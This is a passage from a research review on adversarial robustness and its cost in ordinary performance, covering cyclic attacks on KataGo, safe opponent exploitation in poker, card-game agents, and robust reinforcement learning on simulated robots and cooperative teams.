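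KataGo's handicap mode shows how a limited program can benefit from adapting to its usual opponents. The Go teacher Nate Morse explained to Lantz in *go lives* that KataGo learned this mode by playing with more search than its opponent. In this mode, it tries aggressive moves that a weaker player is unlikely to answer correctly, though an opponent as strong as KataGo could punish some of them.

### What more search repaired

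Every attacker won less often when the program under attack searched more, but the size of the drop varied widely. The table gives each attacker's win rate at two levels of search by its opponent. Attackers used 600 visits throughout.

| Program under attack | Attacker | Less search | More search |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | Original cyclic attacker | 97% at 4,096 visits | 72% at 10 million |
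| KataGo, December 2023 | Cyclic attacker trained against it | 65% at 4,096 | 27% at 65,536 |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Large-ring attacker | 75% at 4,096 | 56% at 65,536 |
| v9 | Ninth attacker from the loop | 59% at 4,096 | 42% at 65,536 |
| v9 | Fresh attacker | 81% at 512 | 4% at 4,096 |
| v9 | Attacker that opens by passing | 91% at 512 | 5% at 4,096 |

For the last two attackers, eight times as much search almost removed the problem. The gift attack also became much less effective above about 1,000 visits. It depends on a mistake whose consequences appear within a few moves, so a moderately deep search can find them.

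In the most durable cyclic attacks, the losing mistake can come many moves before the capture. To avoid it, the search has to look far ahead in one part of the board, which it is unlikely to do when the network is confident that the ring of stones is safe. KataGo still lost 72% of a 50-game sample against the original attacker when searching with 10 million visits per move, which takes over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware.

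More search also improves play against ordinary opponents, so a drop in an attack's win rate does not alone show that search corrects a particular weakness. Tseng and colleagues therefore compared each attack with games between two copies of the same program, one with a fixed amount of search. The program needed more extra search to beat its strongest attackers than to beat its own copy, so by this standard search was an inefficient way to repair the worst weaknesses.

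The attackers won games even when they searched less than their opponents, so extra search alone does not explain their wins. Tseng and colleagues tested the gift attacker and the two attackers in the last rows of the table against victims using 512 visits. These attackers won between 13% and 29% of games with no search, and between 55% and 91% with 64 visits.

### Changing the network

KataGo's developer had suggested that the network's design might be responsible. Until recently, KataGo used convolutional networks, which process the board by combining information from small neighbourhoods. Such a network might learn a local test for whether a group is safe, and the test might fail on a large ring. A transformer can directly combine information from any parts of the board, however far apart they are.

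Tseng and colleagues replaced the convolutional layers with a vision transformer, a type of network designed for images, and trained the new program from scratch by self-play. With 65,536 visits, it played at about the level of the best humans and won two of three games against professionals. The original attacker, which had never trained against a transformer, won 2.5% of games against it at 512 visits. But after further training, the attacker won 78% of games at 65,536 visits.

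The transformer became vulnerable early in training, and more so as its playing strength increased. A convolutional network trained the same way became vulnerable at a lower playing strength, so the transformer may have been slightly more robust for its level. But the transformer was slower to train and weaker for the same amount of computing. The convolutional network played about as well as a medium-sized transformer with five times as many parameters.

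*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) reports that a network alternating convolutional and transformer layers lowered the cyclic attacker's average success rate from 70% to 24%. The mixed network was also stronger in ordinary play, raising the win rate against four KataGo networks from 54% to 61%. These gains suggest that the earlier design left considerable room to improve robustness and ordinary play together. But the test used a known attack. The paper leaves other adversarial strategies to future work, and the results from KataGo and v9 suggest that an attacker trained against the mixed network would win more often.

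KataGo has since moved to transformers. According to its public training log, the first official release to support them came out in July 2026, and self-play switched to them in late August. The log lists them as stronger and more efficient than all earlier networks, so the weaker play of the 2024 vision transformer was a fault of that version rather than of the design. The log contains no new defence against cyclic attacks and no test of the new networks against them. According to Morse, the developers still collect positions that KataGo misjudges and train on them, so the training data may cover more kinds of ring than it did in 2024. Better ordinary play is no evidence that the new networks resist these attacks, because the 2024 transformer became more vulnerable as it improved.

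Today's KataGo is clearly strong in ordinary play. In 2026 it played a three-game match against Shin Jinseo, the world's top-ranked player, who started each game with a two-stone handicap worth about 18 points. Shin lost the first game and won the other two. KataGo played without its handicap mode, which may have helped Shin. In the second game, Shin also benefited from having memorized a long, complicated opening sequence, while KataGo had to work out each move.

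## How large is the nominal cost in other games and in control tasks?

In other games and in control tasks, the measured reduction in a policy's ordinary score from robust training ranges from nothing to 72%. Some robust policies do better than ordinary ones when there is no attack. Much of this variation comes from how well researchers trained the policies they compared. In poker, some loss remains even with better training, because a player who wants a guarantee against every opponent has to pass up some winnings against weak ones.

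### Poker: the winnings a safe player gives up

An equilibrium strategy for two-player poker is a minimax policy. It can't lose to any opponent on average over both seats, but it isn't designed to exploit an opponent's particular mistakes. If the usual opponents are weak, its nominal cost is the extra money that an exploiting strategy would win from them.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SafeAdapt-Poker*, describe a program that tries to win some of this money at limited risk. It starts from the anchor, a fixed policy that approximates an equilibrium, and learns about its opponent from the actions it sees. At each decision, it works as follows:

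1. It proposes several mixtures of the anchor and a policy that exploits the opponent's habits.
2. A risk model estimates how likely each mixture is to lose more than a set amount compared with the anchor. The program discards any mixture above a risk limit.
3. Every departure from the anchor uses up part of a budget for the whole session, measured in KL divergence. A second model estimates what that part of the budget could earn later.
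4. The program picks the mixture with the highest expected gain after subtracting this future value. It returns to the anchor if the budget runs out or if the opponent's recent play no longer resembles its earlier play.

The budget $B$ also guarantees that the program's average result differs from the anchor's by at most $U\sqrt{2B}$, where $U$ is the most that can be won or lost in a session. With a budget of 0.04, that limit is 28% of $U$, so the guarantee is weak and the evidence for safety comes mainly from tests.

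Hu and colleagues tested the program in a simplified version of no-limit hold'em, against twelve opponents kept out of its training. Results are in thousandths of a big blind (the larger of the two forced bets) per hand, or mbb. A player who folded every hand would lose 750 mbb. The table includes OX-Search, which searches for ways to exploit an opponent within safety limits, and StratFormer, a transformer network trained to recognise and exploit opponents.

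| Program | Average gain over the anchor | Change against the worst opponent | Winnings of a simple attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor | 0 | 0 | 42.6 |
| OX-Search | +34.2 | −17.2 | 48.3 |
| StratFormer | +38.5 | −28.3 | 61.8 |
| SafeAdapt-Poker | +42.7 | −9.6 | 34.2 |

Staying with the anchor therefore gives up at least 42.7 mbb per hand against these opponents. SafeAdapt-Poker did better than OX-Search and StratFormer on all three measures, so those two programs could have become safer without winning less.

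The loss of 9.6 mbb is the worst result among twelve opponents, and a best response would probably cause a larger loss. The simple attacker in the last column, known as a local best response, picks a good reply at each decision without planning the rest of the hand. It won less from SafeAdapt-Poker than from the anchor, which suggests that adapting made the program safer. But in Leduc poker, where Hu and colleagues could calculate exploitability, it rose from 0.016 for the anchor to 0.026 for SafeAdapt-Poker, compared with 0.041 for OX-Search and 0.052 for StratFormer.

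Even these calculations cover only a single hand, with the program's information about its opponent held fixed. An opponent could play badly until the program adapts, then switch strategies. In a scripted test of this, SafeAdapt-Poker took about 12 hands after the switch to steadily outperform the anchor again, and OX-Search took about 22. An opponent trained to time the switch might do better than the script.

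Hu and colleagues also varied the budget in Leduc poker. The last column of the next table, calculated from their averages, shows how much nominal gain was lost for each unit of improvement against the worst opponent.

| Budget | Gain against weak opponents | Change against the worst opponent | Price of the step from the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited | +0.104 | −0.092 | – |
| Large | +0.075 | −0.020 | 0.4 |
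| Medium | +0.063 | −0.012 | 1.7 |
| Small | +0.044 | −0.008 | 4.9 |
| Very small | +0.026 | −0.005 | 5.1 |
| None (anchor) | 0 | 0 | 5.5 |

The nominal gain lost per unit of reduction in the worst-case loss rises at every step, as the theory of the frontier predicts. The first limit on adaptation removes nearly four fifths of the worst-case loss and only about a quarter of the gain. Returning all the way to the anchor then gives up several units of nominal gain for each further unit of reduction. The last three ratios are imprecise because they depend on very small differences in the worst-case column.

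### A few very weak opponents can supply most of the gain

*StratFormer* (Caen, Winands and Soemers, 2026) trained a network in two stages. The network first learned to predict opponents' actions while an equilibrium strategy chose the moves. It then learned to imitate a mixture of that strategy and the best response to its current opponent, with more weight on the best response against more exploitable opponents.

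In Leduc poker, StratFormer won an average of 0.106 big blinds per hand more than the equilibrium strategy did against the same twelve opponents. One extremely aggressive opponent accounted for 65% of the total gain, and the average gain against the other eleven was only 0.041. Against an equilibrium player, StratFormer did 0.050 worse than the equilibrium strategy. Its nominal advantage therefore depends heavily on how often it faces such aggressive players.

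StratFormer also did badly against one of the weak opponents, a player who called somewhat too often. It won 0.171 less per hand than the equilibrium strategy would have. Caen and colleagues suggest that it bluffed too much against someone who rarely folds.

The small loss against an equilibrium player is weak evidence that StratFormer is safe. An equilibrium player doesn't adjust to exploit its opponent, so even a highly exploitable policy, such as always playing heads in matching pennies, may lose nothing against one. StratFormer's exploitability, which was about three times the anchor's in the tests by Hu and colleagues, is a better measure of the risk.

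Caen and colleagues also trained a version on best responses alone. In a shorter test, it gained 0.102 on average and scored −0.101 against an equilibrium player. Another version, which gave the equilibrium strategy half the weight throughout, scored +0.010 against an equilibrium player. Against the weak opponents, it did 0.042 worse than the equilibrium strategy, so this much weight on the safe target removed the whole nominal gain. Each result comes from a single test of 1,500 hands per opponent, so small differences may be due to chance.

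### Card games where robustness came without a loss

In Legends of Code and Magic, players build decks of cards and then battle with the cards they draw. When the battle begins, there are about $2^{101}$ possibilities for the cards a player can't see. ByteRL, which won the 2022 competition, is a neural network that plays without search. In *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks*, Rubin (2026) trained a network to imitate the runner-up and added search. At each turn, the search samples possible hidden cards, simulates one enemy reply to each plan and chooses the plan with the best average result. Rubin tested only the battle, with identical decks for both sides.

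Under the official time limit, Rubin's network won 26.8% of its games against ByteRL when it played without search and 51.35% when it used search. The second figure comes from 10,000 games and has a 95% confidence interval of 50.37% to 52.33%, so the network with search is almost equal to ByteRL in direct play.

ByteRL and the searching agent performed very differently when Rubin trained attackers against frozen copies of them. The attackers eventually won 90.1% of games against ByteRL, but only 61.9% against a version of the searching agent that sampled 16 possibilities per move. In an untimed match, a version of the searching agent had won 50.5% of games against ByteRL, but that version sampled 64 possibilities and did not know the opponent's deck list. The attacked versions did know it, so the near-even match and the resistance to attack were measured on different versions of the agent.

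More search did not make the agent safer. The attackers won 69.3% of games against a version that sampled 64 possibilities. Sampling fewer possibilities may have made the agent's moves less predictable, or the difference may be due to chance in training the attackers. The experiment also can't show how much of the robustness came from search, because ByteRL uses a different network and Rubin's own network was not tested against the attack without search. Search also used about 0.9 GB of memory, well over the competition's 256 MB limit.

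Holeček and Lisý found an even larger contrast between performance in matches and performance under attack. Their program, NashDreamer, learns a simulator from real games and trains its policy on both real and simulated games. They added it to two existing training methods for games with hidden information, regularised Nash dynamics (RNaD) and magnetic mirror descent (MMD), and compared each combination with the same method trained on real games alone.

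The table gives results from the end of training for a 13-card version of the bidding game Goofspiel and for Battleship on a 5 by 5 board. To estimate NashConv, Holeček and Lisý trained ten attackers for each side and kept the best result, so the figures are lower bounds. Lower numbers mean the attackers gained less.

| Game and method | Win rate with the simulator against the version without | NashConv without | NashConv with |
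|---|---|---|---|
| Goofspiel, RNaD | 49.7% | 0.356 | 0.168 |
| Goofspiel, MMD | 48.9% | 0.732 | 0.763 |
| Battleship, RNaD | 56.7% | 1.155 | 1.169 |
| Battleship, MMD | 56.5% | 1.022 | 0.817 |

In Goofspiel with RNaD, the simulator halved NashConv and left match results even, so matches alone would not have shown the gain in robustness. In Battleship, the simulator improved match results but not robustness with RNaD, and improved both with MMD. None of the four comparisons shows a clear gain in robustness at the expense of match results.

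In Battleship, choosing between the two methods involves a trade-off between winning matches and being hard to exploit. NashDreamer with RNaD beat every other version in matches, winning 61.5% of its games against NashDreamer with MMD, but it was the second most exploitable of the five versions tested. NashDreamer with MMD was the least exploitable. Longer training might still improve both. The match advantage of NashDreamer with RNaD over ordinary RNaD fell from 66.7% to 56.7% during training, which suggests that the ordinary version was still catching up.

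### When training under attack does not help

Kujur studied an adversary that removes legal moves and found that policies did not recover when they kept training under the attack. The table gives results for a policy in standard Leduc poker, where the adversary had already learned which moves to remove.

| Use of the attack | Average score per hand |
|---|---|
| No moves removed | +0.05 |
| Moves removed only during testing | −0.58 |
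| Training continued with moves removed | −2.65 |
| New policy trained from scratch with the same moves removed | −2.71 |

The policy's apparent decline in handling the attack after training may reflect a change in the opponent. When Kujur removed moves only during testing, the opponent had learned to play against someone with every move available, but during continued training it could learn which moves that player had lost. In the tiny game of Kuhn poker, the attacked player scored −0.98 when the opponent kept learning and −0.84 when it stayed fixed, but the second score varied too much to show how much the opponent's learning mattered.

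Kujur describes the result as a failure to adapt, but the retrained policy may already have been playing almost as well as the remaining moves allowed. Removing a move may sharply lower the best score the player can achieve. Leduc poker is small enough that a researcher could compute an equilibrium with the moves removed and see how much of the loss was avoidable.

Kujur also tried two defences. Randomly removing moves during training raised the score under attack from −2.45 to −1.82, although the margins of error overlap. A policy trained with a collection of fixed random removals scored −2.64. Random removals seldom affect the few decisions where a missing move does the most harm, so they may prepare a policy poorly for a targeted attack. Kujur did not report how the defended policies played with all moves restored, so their nominal cost is unknown.

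### Simulated robots

In the robot experiments by Li and colleagues, training against the strongest adversary lowered ordinary returns by 32% to 72%. The experiments also included three established defences against false observations. SA-PPO penalises the network when a small change in what it observes changes its actions. RADIAL-PPO uses calculated limits on how far a disturbance could change the network's output. WocaR-PPO estimates the worst-case return and trains the policy to improve it, with a penalty similar to SA-PPO's. Each cell in the table gives the return without an attack, then the lowest return under six kinds of attack.

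| Robot | Ordinary training | SA-PPO | RADIAL-PPO | WocaR-PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,081 / 79 | 3,518 / 1,286 | 3,254 / 993 | 3,629 / 1,171 |
| Walker2d | 4,662 / 336 | 4,875 / 997 | 2,531 / 426 | 4,226 / 1,064 |
| HalfCheetah | 5,048 / −213 | 4,780 / 1,443 | 4,739 / 1,327 | 4,723 / 2,270 |
| Ant | 5,381 / −3,107 | 5,367 / 2,355 | 4,358 / 2,364 | 4,069 / 1,830 |

All three defences raised the lowest return on every robot. Their effect on ordinary performance ranged from an 18% gain for WocaR-PPO on Hopper to a 46% loss for RADIAL-PPO on Walker2d. SA-PPO never lost more than about 5%. On Walker2d, SA-PPO beat RADIAL-PPO both with and without an attack, so RADIAL-PPO's larger nominal loss did not make it more robust to these attacks. WocaR-PPO's lowest return on Walker2d was slightly higher than SA-PPO's, but the difference was far smaller than the variation between episodes.

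The size of the attacks used in training also matters. Schott and colleagues trained a HalfCheetah policy for 20 million steps, then trained copies of it against different attacks. Policies trained on attacks of one fixed size did well mainly near that size, while training on random sizes gave broader protection. Policies trained on the reward-preserving attacks described earlier, which become weaker where a strong attack would leave no way to succeed, did better than either. With the preservation setting at 0.6, the policy had a higher ordinary return and did better at every size of the main attack. A weak starting point can't explain the advantage, because all the policies started from the same network, but the result comes from one robot and three training runs per setting.

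A team of cooperating agents trained only to withstand the most destructive hostile member also usually performs below its best when no member is hostile. In *Bayesian Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Against Unknown Adversaries*, Kazari and Dán (2026) therefore train a team for several kinds of adversary and for no adversary at all.

They first measure how badly each hostile policy hurts a reference team trained only to cooperate. If the reference team earns $V_{\max}$ when everyone is loyal, $V_{\min}$ under the worst attack and $V$ under a particular attack, the severity of that attack is

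$$\frac{V_{\max} - V}{V_{\max} - V_{\min}}.$$

Kazari and Dán divide attack severity into $K$ equal bands, train the most damaging adversary within each band, and train the team against all of them. During play, the agents update their beliefs about whether a teammate is hostile and how severe the attack is, so they can cooperate normally unless they see evidence of hostility.

With $K$ bands, a policy prepared for attacks in band $k$ falls short of the best possible response to them by at most $k/K$ of the difference between $V_{\max}$ and $V_{\min}$. Suppose the reference team earns 100 when everyone is loyal, 0 under the worst attack and 70 under a milder one. The milder attack has a severity of 0.3, which puts it in the second of five bands, where the shortfall is at most 40. With a single band, which means preparing only for the worst case, the limit is 100. These limits apply when the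 agents can see the full state and already know the band, so they exclude any reward the team loses while working out whom to trust. In simulations, the method outperformed earlier robust methods under a wide variety of attacks.

### What separates costs from gains?

The next table sorts examples from these studies by their effect on ordinary performance. Each arrow points from the less robust version to the more robust one.

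| Effect | Study and comparison | Nominal result | Result under shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Li and colleagues, HalfCheetah: ordinary → strongest-adversary training | 5,048 → 1,412 | −213 → 1,079 under false observations |
| Cost | Hu and colleagues, Leduc poker: unlimited → large budget | +0.104 → +0.075 | −0.092 → −0.020 against the worst test opponent |
| No clear cost | Li and colleagues, Ant: ordinary → SA-PPO | 5,381 → 5,367 | −3,107 → 2,355 under false observations |
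| No clear cost | Rubin: ByteRL → searching agent | Nearly even in direct play | Trained attacker wins 90% → 62% |
| No clear cost | Holeček and Lisý, Goofspiel: RNaD without → with simulator | Even in direct play | NashConv 0.356 → 0.168 |
| Gain | Holeček and Lisý, Battleship: MMD without → with simulator | Wins 56.5% in direct play | NashConv 1.022 → 0.817 |
| Gain | Li and colleagues, Hopper: ordinary → WocaR-PPO | 3,081 → 3,629 | 79 → 1,171 under false observations |
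| Unknown | Kujur, Leduc poker: standard training → random removals | Not reported | −2.45 → −1.82 with moves removed |

Attack strength explains much of the drop in ordinary performance on the robots, where training against the milder adversary used by Li and colleagues led to higher returns than training against the strongest one, with or without an attack. The share of robust training matters too, but few studies vary it alone. Adding the ordinary objective to training against the strongest adversary restored most of the lost return on the robots. In Go, a network whose training data was 10% adversarial showed no clear loss in a short test, while larger shares often weakened the network. Caen and colleagues found that giving the equilibrium strategy half the weight removed StratFormer's advantage over weak opponents. No single share is likely to suit all these tasks, because a share that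 is harmless with mild attacks could be far too large with stronger ones.

A weak baseline can make a loss in ordinary performance look like a gain. On Hopper, all three established defences had higher ordinary returns than ordinary training, which scored 3,081. But ordinary training scored 4,128 on Hopper in the experiments by Belaire and colleagues, and against that baseline the three defences would show losses of 12% to 21%. These percentages are rough because the two studies may have used different training settings, but they still cast doubt on the apparent gain.

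The card games have a similar problem, because the more robust agents also had additional resources. Rubin's agent could search during play, while ByteRL could not. NashDreamer trained on simulated games as well as real ones. In smaller games, it used about ten times as many training steps as ordinary RNaD, including simulated steps, to reach similar exploitability. Extra steps alone don't explain its advantage in Goofspiel, since a version of RNaD that reused old games to get more training did worse. These results show that an agent can become more robust without playing worse, but they don't show how much ordinary performance an agent would lose by becoming more robust if it had already made full use of the same resources.
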